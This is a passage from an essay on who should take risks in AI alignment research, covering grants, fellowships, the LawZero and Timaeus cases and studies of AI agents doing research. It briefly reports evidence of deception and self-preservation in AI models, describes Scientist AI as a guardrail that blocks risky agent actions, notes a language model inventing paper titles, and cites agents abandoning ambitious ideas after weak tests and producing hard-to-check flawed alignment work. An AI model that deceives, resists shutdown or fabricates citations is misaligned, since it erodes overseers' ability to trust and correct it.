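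The founders also faced less scientific uncertainty than Murfet had, since by 2023 there was a body of theory to build on. Hoogland had served an apprenticeship in alignment before he took the step, which fits the argument for learning the craft first. In this case, early-career researchers took a large personal risk for an older colleague's idea rather than for an unorthodox idea of their own.

### Bengio and LawZero

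Yoshua Bengio was already one of the most senior researchers in AI when he launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montréal that works on safe AI, on 3 June 2025. He had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for his work on neural networks, and the nonprofit's announcement (LawZero, 2025) calls him the world's most-cited AI researcher. It says he founded LawZero in response to evidence of deception and self-preservation in current models.

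LawZero's main project is a system Bengio calls Scientist AI. Unlike the agents most companies are trying to build, which pursue goals by taking actions, Scientist AI would have no goals of its own. It would form theories about the world, track how uncertain each one is, and answer questions with probabilities. It could also be used as a guardrail for other companies' agents. For example, an agent managing a hospital's computers might propose switching off a server. The guardrail would estimate the chance that this causes serious harm and block the action if the chance is above a limit people have set. Bengio hopes that a system without goals would have no reason to lie.

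The project could fail if a system can't be trained to predict well enough without acquiring something like goals, or if its estimates are wrong in the unusual situations where they matter. In Axios' *AI pioneer Bengio launches $30M nonprofit to rethink safety* (2025), Bengio said that "the training principle is completely different" from the usual one, though it can use much of the recent progress in machine learning. The project is therefore a risky departure from the direction most of the industry has taken.

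Bloomberg's *AI Pioneer Launches Research Group to Help Build Safer Agents* (2025) reported a team of more than 15 researchers and $30 million from backers including Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and one of Eric Schmidt's philanthropic organisations. The Decoder also lists Open Philanthropy as a funder and reports that Bengio chose a nonprofit to shield the research from market and government pressure. According to Fortune (2026), the backers included the Gates Foundation by January 2026.

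Bengio expected the first $30 million to pay for about 18 months of basic research. With 15 researchers, that is about $1.3 million a year each, much of it presumably for computing. He raised the money before the organisation had any results of its own. A doctoral student with the same proposal would probably not have raised a tenth as much. Because the organisation doesn't sell products, Bengio needs to keep raising money, and Axios noted that larger rounds may be difficult. He said he didn't expect funding to be an obstacle, and named governments as possible backers.

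Bengio mostly risked time and some reputation. *Fortune* still described him as a professor at the Université de Montréal seven months after the launch, and he would keep his Turing Award even if the organisation failed. His donors and the researchers he hired took the larger risk. Donors could lose their money, and the researchers had joined an organisation with about a year and a half of funding. They would have to look for jobs if it ran out, although having worked with him would probably help them find one.

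Bengio was also something of a newcomer to alignment. He had spent decades in machine learning but, by *Fortune*'s account, only a few years as one of the industry's most alarmed voices. He also had security, fame and deep knowledge of the technology, whereas the imaginary physicist in the first section had the security but would have had to learn the technology. If LawZero succeeds, supporters of senior researchers and supporters of newcomers could both cite it as evidence.

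Scientist AI hasn't succeeded yet, and it is too early for it to have failed. The survey, which covers work up to the end of November 2025, lists only two outputs for it, the paper in which Bengio and his co-authors proposed it and one by researchers elsewhere. Arb Research estimates that between one and ten people work on the agenda full-time, fewer than the team that Bloomberg described, perhaps because some of LawZero's staff do other work. In January 2026 Bengio told Fortune that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" because his research now pointed to a technical solution. He knows the work better than anyone, but a founder's confidence after seven months is weak evidence that the agenda will succeed.

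### Programmes that nobody remembers

The thirteen programmes all survived long enough for someone to list them. Arb Research tries to track work that has ended, but its section for inactive work, the "graveyard", has two entries. It also lists three organisations that were active but published nothing it knew of. Those are small numbers for a field with about 70 agendas. If only one in ten agendas ended each year, seven would have ended since the previous edition.

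It is more likely that most endings go unrecorded than that programmes very rarely end, because the surveyors redraw their categories every year and an agenda can disappear from the survey by merging into another. They also say that the 2025 categories depend less on charisma and more on the type of solution, so a programme based almost entirely on one person's vision is less likely than before to get its own entry.

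A small programme can easily drop out of a survey. The 2023 edition of the survey included Steven Byrnes's work on social instincts, but *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* initially omitted it. The editors put it back after Byrnes commented that it was missing. He was still working and still reading the survey, but someone who had spent three years on a different theory of social instincts, got nowhere and taken a job in software would have had no reason to write in.

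The survey's methods add to the problem. The surveyors spent about two hours on each entry, used only public information, and acknowledge in their *Methodology* that they mostly capture "legible work on legible problems", meaning work that someone could already turn into a paper. High-risk projects are seldom at that stage in their first years. The survey also contains mistakes. A commenter from AE Studio, which has its own entry, reported under *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* that the titles of the studio's three listed papers and of a supposed critique had been invented, apparently by a language model. The surveyors used such models for sorting and formatting. The entry now has different titles and no critique. Wrong titles do little harm to a table like the one above, but they are a reason to treat the survey's staff estimates as rough.

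Missing failures could bias a comparison by age in either direction. If early-career researchers' failed programmes are easier to forget than those of famous scientists, a list of surviving programmes makes early-career founders look more reliable than they are. On the other hand, a famous scientist may be able to keep a failing programme going with new grants, so that it still appears in the survey as active. An active programme has staff and funding but may not have made progress.

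Staff numbers don't measure a programme's success. Reverse engineering has by far the most people in the table, although Google DeepMind's team has given up on reverse engineering models completely. Heuristic explanations has at most ten people, but reaching its goal would be very valuable. Success would have to mean something like producing a result that other teams use or passing a test the founders set in advance, and nobody yet knows whether most of the thirteen programmes have succeeded in that sense.

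### The base rate

Even if the completed table showed that nine of the thirteen founders had spent less than five years in alignment when they started, we would need to know what share of the whole field were newcomers at the time to tell whether newcomers are bolder.

Arb Research estimates that the field is growing by about 20% a year. At that rate, if nobody leaves, about 60% of the people in it arrived within the last five years. One would then expect about eight of thirteen founders to be newcomers even if experience made no difference at all, and a result of nine or more would turn up by luck about a third of the time. With a different rate of growth, the same nine founders mean something else:

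| Growth of the field each year | Share with under five years in it | Newcomers expected among 13 founders | Chance of nine or more by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 40% | 5.2 | 3% |
| 20% | 60% | 7.8 | 35% |
| 38% | 80% | 10.4 | 90% |

In the first row, nine newcomers would be fair evidence that newcomers start more than their share of programmes, but in the last row nine would be slightly fewer than expected. The field has probably had some years like the last row, when almost everyone was new and so most potential founders were too.

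The calculation also depends on founders coming from inside the field, and Bengio and Murfet didn't. For Bengio, the comparison group would be every eminent machine-learning researcher who could have launched a safety programme and didn't. By a rough estimate from the early 2020s, there were about 300 alignment researchers worldwide and perhaps 100,000 people in machine learning. If 1% of the larger group were eminent, that is 1,000 people, and one LawZero among them would be a very low rate. But that rate reflects how few eminent researchers have tried as much as how well they do when they try.

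A funder choosing between two applicants needs to know the success rate per attempt. Calculating it would require counting all the researchers at each career stage who began a high-risk alignment programme, including those who gave up after six months, and judging them by the same standard after the same number of years. The data would also have to record career age, time in the field and job security separately, since Murfet, Hoogland and Bengio each had a different combination.

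They would also need many more cases than alignment has. Suppose that early-career founders succeed in 5% of their attempts and senior founders in 10%. A study would need about 430 attempts by each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. The whole survey has about 70 agendas. Only a very large difference would show up in a sample that small, something like one group succeeding in half of its attempts and the other hardly ever succeeding.

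Funders could start collecting the missing data on failed projects now, because they see applications from people whose projects later disappear. If the main alignment funders recorded each applicant's career age and job security at the time of the grant, and checked five years later what had happened to every project, there would at least be a record of the failures.

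## Do grants reserved for early-career scientists produce bolder research?

Older and larger science funders have kept records like these for years, including records of rejected applicants. Some also reserve grants for early-career scientists, partly to encourage high-risk projects. If the insurance argument is right, five years of protected money should make a young scientist bolder. But reviewers also have to pick people with bold ideas, and they may not.

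### Why funders set money aside

In American biomedicine, scientists usually become independent by winning an R01, the NIH's standard grant for a laboratory's own project. Scientists with PhDs won their first major NIH grant at an average age of 34.3 in 1970 and 41.7 in 2004. Gingras and colleagues mention forecasts that the average for new grantees could reach 48 or even 54 by 2016, but it didn't. According to NIH's *Age at First R01-Equivalent Award Remains Stable Since FY21* (2026), the average for scientists with PhDs was 42.1 in the 2025 financial year, and the median for all first-time winners has been 42 or 43 every year since 2021.

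One obstacle for young scientists is the need for preliminary data, meaning early results that suggest a project will work. Producing them takes equipment and money, so reviewers who expect them favour people who already have a laboratory. These reviewers also favour incremental projects, because a project with convincing early results is already less risky. NIH (2026) acknowledges that early-stage scientists may have exceptionally innovative ideas but lack the data needed to do well in its usual review.

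The NIH also gives priority in its ordinary competitions to "early stage investigators", who are within ten years of their final degree or clinical training and have never won a major NIH grant. It reviews their applications separately from those of established scientists. In 2025, 18.9% of early stage investigators won a major grant, compared with 19.6% of established scientists who already had secure NIH funding for the next year (NIH, 2026).

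The applicants with the lowest success rate, 10.0%, had also never won a major NIH grant, but they were more than ten years past their training. Their median age was 49. The tenured physicist would be in this group if she moved into biology instead of alignment. Some of the gap may reflect weaker applications, but a preference based on years since the doctorate doesn't help older newcomers, who may be just as likely to bring in new ideas.

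Grants have also become much harder to win. NIH (2026) reports that the success rate for major grant applications fell from 21.6% in 2023 to 13.0% in 2025. Over the same two years, the number of early-stage winners fell from 1,587 to 1,144, partly because the NIH began paying for more grants in full upfront.

### How three of the schemes work

The NIH runs two schemes for risky early-career work. The New Innovator Award is for scientists who have, or are about to have, their own laboratory, and the Early Independence Award lets people skip the postdoc stage. The European Research Council (ERC), which funds basic research for the European Union, offers Starting Grants in every field. The table gives the terms for the latest rounds, as set out by the NIH and by ERC (2026).

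| | New Innovator Award | Early Independence Award | ERC Starting Grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum size | $475,000 a year, plus overheads | $350,000 a year, plus overheads | €1.5 million in total, plus up to €1 million in extra funding |
| Length | five years | up to five years | up to five years |
| Who can apply | early-stage investigators with an independent post by September 2027 | people finishing a doctorate or clinical training between May 2025 and September 2027 who don't yet run their own research | people who defended a PhD in the ten years before January 2027 |
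| Expected awards | about 30 | about 10 | about 373 |

Applicants for a New Innovator Award write an essay of up to ten pages without a detailed experimental plan, and preliminary data are optional. They must explain what makes the approach unusually innovative and what they will do if it doesn't work. Winners can change direction if they think another idea is better. Reviewers still look for a record of "unusual innovation or creativity", so applicants need some earlier bold work to point to.

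Early Independence applicants need a university that will give them an independent post, which can be temporary and conditional on the award. NIH (2026) asks them to show that they have considered the main risks and alternatives. Preliminary data are also optional, but reviewers will judge any that applicants include, which probably helps those with good results.

ERC applicants must show that their proposal is ground-breaking and ambitious. The council lists high-risk research among its aims but also expects some evidence that the applicant can work independently, such as an important paper written without their doctoral supervisor. A scientist can hold only one Starting Grant in a career.

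The two NIH schemes provided only 53 of the 1,735 first major grants in 2025, or about 3%. Most early-career scientists who win NIH money therefore go through ordinary review, regardless of what NIH says about wanting risky ideas.

### Do panels choose people with bold records?

Veugelers, Wang and Stephan, who devised the measure of novelty based on new journal pairs, tested this on the ERC's early years in *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research* (2022). They studied about 10,000 applications from 2007 to 2013, when the ERC described its mission as "high-risk/high-gain". They had all the funded applications and samples of the rejected ones. They couldn't read the proposals, so they used each applicant's earlier papers as a sign of their taste for risk. They counted an applicant as highly novel if at least one paper from the previous five years was among the 1% most novel in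 its field and year. About 14% of applicants qualified.

At first sight, panels treated these people almost the same as everyone else. But applicants with highly novel papers were also more likely to have highly cited ones, and a paper among the 1% most cited roughly doubled an applicant's chance of a grant. Veugelers and colleagues therefore separated the two, while also allowing for field, country, gender, year and number of papers. Suppose an applicant with neither kind of paper had a 10% chance, which was about the average success rate. The estimates then imply these chances:

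| Papers in the five years before applying | Early-career applicant | Established applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Neither highly novel nor highly cited | 10% | 10% |
| Highly novel, not highly cited | 6% | 8% |
| Highly cited, not highly novel | 21% | 20% |
| Both | 16% | 15% |

A record of novel work lowered an applicant's chances at a funder that had asked for risky research. Having highly cited papers as well made up for this, but applicants with both novel and highly cited papers still did worse than those with highly cited papers but no novel ones.

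Veugelers and colleagues conclude that panels were less tolerant of novelty in early-career applicants, but this part of the result is weaker. Overall, the estimated penalty for novelty was about a quarter larger for early-career applicants than for established ones, a gap well within the margin of error. Among highly cited applicants, the penalty was about the same at both stages. Even the clearest difference, in the second row of the table, could be due to chance. In the peer-reviewed version, *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research*, Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2025) keep the conclusion about early-career applicants and add that the penalty is larger for people outside the top host institutions.

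Panels can penalise risk even when no member dislikes it. ERC panels usually try to reach a consensus, and people tend to disagree more about risky proposals. Suppose five reviewers give a risky proposal scores of 10, 10, 9, 3 and 3, and all give a safe one 8. The safe proposal wins with an average of 8 to 7, although three of the five reviewers preferred the risky one. Some reviewers also worry about failure. One ERC panel member advised applicants not to be fooled by the slogan "high risk, high gain" and to remember feasibility.

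Maria Leptin, the ERC's president, replied in Science|Business that unusual combinations of journals are only one kind of novelty, and that the economists hadn't seen the proposals or the panels' comments. She suspects that part of the problem is that proposals spanning several fields need more than one panel to judge them and have a slightly lower chance of success. The ERC has also removed feasibility from the first step of its evaluation, because its governing council decided the criterion was counterproductive for projects with breakthrough potential. Panels may therefore behave differently now. Leptin also said that the penalty doesn't appear among more senior applicants, but the 2022 version of the study found a statistically significant one.

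Other funders show a pattern similar to the ERC's. Veugelers and colleagues describe a French funding scheme for new areas of research, where scientists with novel records were more likely to apply but no more likely to win. In a similar Swiss scheme, they were more likely to apply and less likely to win. Calling a grant "high-risk" seems to affect who applies more than who wins. An American programme let officials fund risky projects without outside review, but they spent only a small part of the money available. Franzoni, Stephan and Veugelers reviewed the wider evidence and also conclude that funding is biased against risky research.

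### Do the winners become bolder?

Panels' caution would matter less if the grant itself made people take risks. To separate the effect of the money from the panels' choices, Veugelers and colleagues compared changes over time, as Azoulay and colleagues did for the Howard Hughes grants. They checked whether each applicant had published a highly novel paper in the five years before applying and in the five years after, then compared the change among winners with the change among losers.

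The grant made no detectable difference to established scientists' chances of publishing highly novel work. Early-career winners became slightly more likely to publish such work, while early-career applicants who lost in the final stage became less likely to. This fits the insurance argument, since most established scientists already had secure jobs.

However, about 60% of the gap between early-career winners and losing finalists came from a fall in novelty among the losers. The method assumes that the winners' novelty would have fallen just as much without the grant. But rejection may itself have made the losers more cautious. Veugelers and colleagues cautiously suggest that the losers had learned that panels don't reward risk. Many would apply again, so they had good reason to adapt. About half of finalists win, so if rejection caused the whole fall, the competition made some finalists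 bolder and others more cautious, with no overall gain in novelty.

The effect is also fragile. It disappeared when the economists counted the 5% most novel papers instead of the top 1%, and when they used a measure similar to Uzzi and colleagues'. It held in the physical sciences and engineering but was not significant in the life sciences. The grants had no detectable effect on the chance of a highly cited paper at either career stage, although five years is a short time to start a new line of work, publish it and have others cite it.

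Comparing New Innovators with ordinary NIH grantees would raise the same selection problem as the Howard Hughes study, since reviewers look for people who have already done unusual work. It would be fairer to compare them with applicants who narrowly missed the award. If 20 narrow winners and 20 near misses entered the study each year, it would take about ten years to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 20% in the share who make a breakthrough.

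### Scientists who just missed a grant

*Early-career setback and future career impact* (2019), by Yang Wang, Benjamin Jones and Dashun Wang, compared junior scientists whose applications for ordinary R01 grants scored just above the funding cut-off with those who scored just below it. Reviewers had rated the two groups almost equally, so which group got the money was largely luck.

Narrowly missing an NIH grant raised the chance that a scientist would permanently leave the NIH system by more than 10 percentage points. Those who left probably include people who moved to industry or other funders as well as some who gave up research. But the near-miss scientists who stayed were more likely than the narrow winners to write highly cited papers.

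This could be another selection problem. If the weakest people leave after a rejection, those who remain will look better even if rejection improved nobody. Suppose each group has 50 strong scientists, 20% of whose papers become hits, and 50 weaker ones, 10% of whose papers do, for an average of 15%. If ten of the weaker scientists leave the near-miss group, its average rises to 15.6%. To test whether such departures explained the result, Jones and his co-authors removed the weakest performers from the winning group until both groups had shrunk by the same share. The near-miss scientists still did better, so they concluded that the setback had probably improved the work of those who persevered.

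This isn't a reason to reject more young scientists. If a tenth of a group leaves research, those who stay have to produce 11% more to keep the group's total the same, and those who leave lose their research careers. The study also doesn't show that rejection makes scientists bolder, because it measured citations, not risk. Its results may even be compatible with the fall in novelty among losing ERC finalists. Highly novel papers are recognized late, so a scientist who turned to safer topics after a rejection might well collect more citations over the next few years.

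### Reserved money in alignment research

Some funders of AI safety work also separate applicants by career stage. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, has separate early-career and senior fellowships in its AI2050 programme. Fellows work on problems, including safety, that must be solved for AI to turn out well by 2050. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, has offered separate fellowships for doctoral students and postdocs. Mentoring programmes such as MATS also take newcomers, but the newcomers don't run their own projects.

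It is too early to judge whether such fellowships lead to bolder research. Veugelers and colleagues thought that even five years after an application might be too short a time, and AI2050 began in 2022, so its first fellows have had less than that. Comparing its early-career fellows with its senior ones wouldn't settle the question, since the two groups start with very different records. A funder that kept its rankings of unsuccessful candidates could compare fellows with candidates at the same career stage who narrowly missed out.

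Alignment researchers can also apply to general science funders, but the eligibility rules suit university careers. ERC Starting Grants are open to any field but require a doctorate and a host institution. None of the three founders of Timaeus had a doctorate in 2023, so none would have qualified.

### When the funded project fails

A scientist with a five-year New Innovator award whose idea fails in the second year can spend the remaining three on something else. Few six-month grants could offer that protection, but her difficulties begin when the award ends.

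She can't renew the award. Because the NIH counts it as a major grant, she has lost her early-stage investigator status and the priority that came with it. If she has no other NIH funding, the NIH classes her as "at risk". In 2025, at-risk scientists had a 16.9% chance of a new major grant, against 18.9% for early-stage applicants. The difference is small, but the at-risk group includes many people whose last project went well, so someone with few papers from the past five years would probably do worse.

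An Early Independence winner could lose more. The median age of recent first-time winners was about 34, and the post may last only as long as the grant. The NIH asks the university whether it expects to keep the scientist afterwards or help them move elsewhere, but doesn't require it to offer a permanent job. An ERC Starting Grant holder can apply for the next grade, the Consolidator Grant, up to 15 years after the doctorate, but the panel will consider the results of the first grant.

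These schemes provide one of the two incentives in Manso's model, tolerance for early failure. The other, a later reward, depends on employers and reviewers who may not know how hard the project was. A funder could partly fix this by having reviewers publish an assessment of each failed project and paying for one more year if the reviewers judge it a good attempt. If 27 of 30 New Innovator projects failed and all 27 qualified, the extra year would add 18% to the cost of the awards.

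## Can senior researchers back high-risk projects that junior researchers carry out?

An early-career scientist who wants her own grant has to persuade a panel that may mark her down for unusual work. She could instead join a high-risk project that a senior researcher has chosen or approved. The senior researcher, here called the sponsor, supplies the money and much of the judgement, while the junior researcher does most of the work. Most university laboratories already run this way, usually without any agreement about what happens to the junior researcher if the project fails.

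### One project against ten

Suppose a sponsor backs ten early-career researchers, each on a separate project with a 10% chance of success. If the projects succeed or fail independently, the sponsor has about a 65% chance of at least one success, which may be enough to satisfy a funder. But on average, nine of the ten researchers will be looking for a job with little to show. The sponsor's chance of at least one success is lower if all ten projects rest on one idea, because they will tend to fail together.

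A supervisor who wants to open a new line of research may ask a student to take the risk in their place, according to earlier work reviewed in *Research independence* (2024), a study of French doctoral students.

Supervisors also have little reason to teach students to choose projects for themselves. Shibayama (2019), in *Sustainable development of science and scientists*, studied 162 professors and 791 doctoral students in Japanese life-science laboratories. Students with more autonomy did better in the long run but produced less at first. The professor loses the early output and usually gets none of the later gain. Some professors made up for this years later through their former students' labour or reputation, but typically when they had given those students little room to explore.

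Even a successful project may help the junior researcher's career less than expected. *The Rise of Teamwork and Career Prospects in Academic Science* (Andalón, de Fontenay and colleagues, 2024) finds that the growth of research teams could account for the whole decline in scientists' prospects of tenure, and argues that universities still mainly reward individuals. When a breakthrough paper has five authors, a hiring committee may give most of the credit to the one it recognises.

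### The supervisor's idea or the student's own

The French study compared the abstracts of 42,630 science and engineering theses with those of papers the students' supervisors published around the same time. It rated students as more independent the less the two resembled each other. Independent students were more likely to start an academic career, and those who did published more articles but received fewer citations. Among students who stayed in academia, independence was associated with better career outcomes in mathematics and physics, but worse ones in engineering and in medicine, biology and chemistry. If alignment is similar, a theorist would lose less by working independently than an experimenter who needs a laboratory's equipment and colleagues.

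However, a student's thesis can also differ from her supervisor's papers because the supervisor assigned her an unfamiliar topic. Some of these "independent" students may have been taking risks on their supervisors' behalf.

American biomedical scientists seem to do better early in their careers when their research stays close to their adviser's. Ding, Liu and colleagues followed 11,289 new faculty members through their first ten years of running their own research in *Advisor–Advisee Research Overlap and Its Implications for Scientists' Early-Career Performance*. Those whose research overlapped more with their adviser's won more NIH grants and published more highly cited papers, and their work was no less disruptive. Further tests suggested that they gained mainly from practical know-how that is hard to write down, and less from the adviser's fame.

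*Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi, 2020) found that protégés did their best work after breaking with their mentor's topics, and when they wrote only a small share of their papers with the mentor. A biologist might still win her first grants by staying near her adviser's subject, then do her best work after she leaves it.

But both studies miss many of the people who most needed protection. Everyone in Ding and colleagues' sample had already become a professor. Sinatra, who led the study of physicists' most-cited papers, told Chemistry World that Ma and colleagues had not considered protégés who never published or who left science early. She asked whether prize-winning mentors have more such protégés.

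### Teams of mixed ages

Studies of team membership provide less evidence of whose idea a project was, but they cover far more papers. *Unveiling the dynamics of team age structure* (2024) draws on 30 million papers from 16 fields. Citations were highest for teams with a moderate average age and a moderate mix of ages, while disruption was highest at the extremes of both measures. A sponsor thirty years into her career and a student in his first year have a moderate average, which is associated with less disruption, but a very wide spread, which is associated with more.

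*Team careers in science* (2024) reports that, among groups that keep publishing together, those whose core included young, emerging and established scientists had the highest average impact, measured by citations after five years. Five years is too soon for most highly novel work to win recognition, so this is better evidence about solid research than about high-risk projects. The result may also arise simply because strong senior scientists attract strong juniors. Kamal and Baten found that beginners did well when their co-authors had records of disruptive work. This finding is closer to the question, and it suggests choosing sponsors more for their past work than for their rank.

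### Mentored fellowships in alignment

Senior alignment researchers often sponsor junior ones through short fellowships. MATS, where one of Timaeus's founders trained, describes its main programme as 10 to 12 weeks of full-time research. Fellows develop their research directions with a mentor and become more independent during the programme. Mentors for the winter 2027 cohort come from AI companies and from nonprofits such as Redwood Research.

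MATS pays fellows in its autumn 2026 cohort (28 September to 4 December) $5,000 a month. The twelve-week winter cohort will receive $6,400 a month, with up to $16,000 a month for computing on the technical tracks. Both cohorts also get housing, meals and travel. Fellows can then apply to continue for 6 to 12 months, with a stipend that MATS puts at $7,680 a month.

MATS reports on one page that roughly 80% of fellows who apply for an extension get one, and on another that over 80% of all fellows do. Both figures can be right only if nearly all fellows apply.

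A fellow whose project fails in the main programme loses only about three months. But the extension usually starts about two weeks after the main programme ends, and it goes to fellows who have shown "strong research potential" by then. Few high-risk projects have any results after twelve weeks, so a fellow who wants to stay has some reason to choose a project that will produce a result in time, although the high acceptance rate should make this pressure mild.

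Anthropic has its own scheme, the Anthropic Fellows Program. One fellow, Chen Yueh-Han, is the first author of *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), the company's August 2026 study of AI agents as alignment researchers. First authors normally get the most credit in machine learning, which partly addresses the worry about hiring committees.

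According to MATS, 75% of people who took part before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. An earlier MATS post put the share in AI safety or security at about 80%, and said around 10% had helped found an organisation or research team. These figures depend on who reports back. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an analysis of a 2025 survey with 123 responses, warns that alumni chose whether to answer and that successful ones were heavily over-represented.

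An applicant also can't learn from an overall figure how fellows fared after a failure. The postdoc in the earlier hiring example needed a 78% chance of a job after a failure. Suppose that 40% of fellows' projects fail and that 90% of the other fellows stay in the field. If 75% of all fellows stayed, then only about 53% of those with failed projects did. Comparing that share with the postdoc's 78% is loose, since some people leave by choice and some jobs in the field are short contracts. MATS could measure the share by recording which projects failed.

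### Terms that would move the risk

Before the work starts, a sponsor could promise four terms that would each shift some of the loss away from the junior partner. These are proposals, not established practice.

- **Salary beyond the project.** The sponsor guarantees, say, six months' pay after the project ends, whatever the result.
- **A reference that states the odds in advance.** The sponsor writes and dates it before the first experiment, giving the chance of success and the reasons for trying anyway. After the project, the sponsor adds only how well the junior partner worked.
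- **Shared authorship of a failure report.** The junior partner is first author, and the sponsor's name goes on it too.
- **An agreed stopping date.** It falls early enough for the junior partner to write up the work and apply for jobs while still on salary.

Without these terms, the postdoc's chance of a job after a failure was 30%. Suppose the extra salary lets her stay for a second round of applications, and that the reference and the report together raise her chance in each round to 50%:

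| Terms | Chance of a job after a failure |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Salary for a second round | 51% |
| Reference and failure report | 50% |
| All of these | 75% |

Together they bring her overall chance with the high-risk project to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.75, or 77.5%, compared with 80% for the ordinary one. She might well accept that gap to work on a problem she cares about. The table overstates her chance in the second round, though, because employers who turned her down once may do so again for the same reason.

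Employers would have reason to distrust the reference, since a sponsor looks better if every failed project seems to have been worth trying. They can check the sponsor's judgment against dated forecasts. If a sponsor gave 30 projects a 10% chance each, about three should have succeeded. If twelve did, the projects were easier than the references claimed. If none did, the forecasts were probably too high, because accurate forecasts would produce that result only about 4% of the time. A sponsor with four past projects has too few for this check and would do better to ask an outside reviewer for the estimate.

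The stopping date protects the junior partner, who has more at stake than the sponsor. A sponsor with ten projects loses little if one drifts for another year, but the person working on it can miss a hiring season.

Salary is the most expensive part of the guarantee. Six months at MATS's extension rate comes to about $46,000 per person. If ten people work on twelve-month projects and nine fail, paying those nine for another six months would increase stipend costs by as much as 45%. The increase would be smaller than that, because some of them would find work before the six months ran out.

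Unlike the employer in Manso's model, a sponsor who meets the junior partner every week can see much of what she does. Sponsors are therefore better placed than distant funders to insure her against failure without paying for idleness. But they may not be able to keep a promise of support. A team leader whom a company can dismiss at short notice can't guarantee anyone else's pay, so the employer or funder has to make the promise too.

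### AI agents as the junior partner

An AI agent has no career to damage, so if its project fails, the sponsor loses money and time. How much of the junior partner's work agents can do depends heavily on whether progress on the project can be scored.

Chen and colleagues set agents built on Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, to correct ten known faults in small AI models, including sycophancy, or agreeing with a user who is wrong. For up to 48 hours, five agents at a time read the literature, proposed training methods, tried each one in about 30 minutes on a single chip and saw how it scored on public tests. For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They covered seven of the faults, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human one, after 6.4 hours on average.

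Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best method was chosen from roughly 150 attempts. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's general abilities intact. Five agents running for 48 hours cost $960 in model use, at the study's rate of $4 an hour each, compared with $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours.

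More surprisingly, thirty runs that started from a researcher's idea did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own. The agents could drop the researcher's idea once something else clearly worked better, so both sets of runs may have drifted towards the same methods. The methods did tend to converge. On sycophancy, 98% of those proposed were versions of one approach that built on published work, so this was incremental research done very fast. When Chen and colleagues made some agents propose only unusual methods, the results on a separate behavioural audit improved for one fault and got worse for another.

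Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested the same model on research with no score to improve. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave an agent six days and $3,000 of model use for each, plus computing. The papers' authors then reviewed what the agent wrote.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors'. Both papers were still clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested their most ambitious ideas on small or artificial datasets, treated the failures as disproof and settled for something weaker. One had planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. When AI reviewers criticised the design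 of the experiments, the agents added caveats and carried on.

Giving up this quickly is especially harmful on a high-risk project, because a negative result from a weak test is little evidence against an idea. If an idea has a 10% chance of being correct, and a quick test would detect a correct idea only 30% of the time, a negative result should lower the chance only to about 7%.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written the work and they had already answered the questions their own way. A repeat of one project with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, including Claude Opus 5, so the result may not hold for long. Both studies used Opus 4.8, so their results probably differ more because of the tasks than because of the model.

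In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, the reviewers could recognise poor work because they had spent months on the same question. A sponsor who gives ten projects to agents won't have that preparation for each one. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that many important tasks in alignment research are hard to check, so agents could produce convincing work with errors that neither the agents nor people notice. Developers would then be confident in an unsafe system.

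Agents therefore reduce the engineering work people must do, but not the need for their judgement. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, people still had to decide which faults mattered and which tests captured them. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, the missing skill was judging what evidence would settle a question and when to turn back. Before agents could do this work, *Parallelizing AI alignment research* (Kidd, 2023) argued that alignment was short of research leads, who can take charge of a direction, and that contributors and engineers were easier to train or hire. Kidd helps to run MATS, so he has an interest in the claim, but both experiments fit it.

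Neither experiment compared researchers by career stage, so neither shows that the people with this judgement are senior. A doctoral student who has spent a year on one question may judge an agent's answer to it better than a professor who is following ten questions.

Kidd also argues that mentorship is the best way to produce research leads. If sponsors hand agents the experiments that newcomers used to run, newcomers may lose the practice through which they learn to judge results. Sponsors could instead have newcomers direct the agents. A newcomer who uses agents to try five independent ideas, each with a 10% chance of success, has a 41% chance that at least one succeeds, but she would have to be able to check the agents' work on all five.

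## How do conditions in alignment research change the answer?

The evidence on tenure, age and newcomers comes mostly from sciences with agreed methods, plenty of qualified reviewers and no deadline. Alignment research has few agreed methods or qualified reviewers, and it may have little time. Its best-paid jobs are at the companies that build AI. People in the field disagree about who should take risks under these conditions.

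### Should alignment researchers be more ambitious?

In *Dan Braun's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong from between late 2025 and May 2026, the interpretability researcher Dan Braun wrote that he wished the median AI safety researcher were "much more ambitious" in choosing problems. Ambitious work, for Braun, means attempts at fundamental problems that would greatly improve people's ability to control AI, such as deep learning theory, agent foundations and Byrnes's work on the brain. He counts applying a sparse autoencoder to a new problem as incremental. He thought jobs and funding were biased against ambition, and he thanked people who had pursued ambitious directions that hadn't worked out, even where others could have predicted the failure.

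One commenter in Braun's thread agreed with him about jobs, because many are at AI companies that steer people towards the companies' current priorities, but not about funding. The commenter was glad that the Alignment Research Center had tried its mathematical theory, but thought that LessWrong readers were generally too credulous about new ambitious directions. Another wrote that having an ambitious research programme is "anti-correlated with experience", and regretted this because people develop research taste through experience. A third argued that the median researcher shouldn't be much more ambitious, because they are probably new to AI safety and may be new to research. If Braun meant the median hour of work, weighted by experience, this commenter would probably agree with him.

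The last two both want more ambition from experienced people, and Braun's view is closer to theirs than his first post suggests. He replied that his remark about the median researcher was only a rough guess, and that he encourages narrowly scoped research, especially for new researchers, as long as they know why they are doing it.

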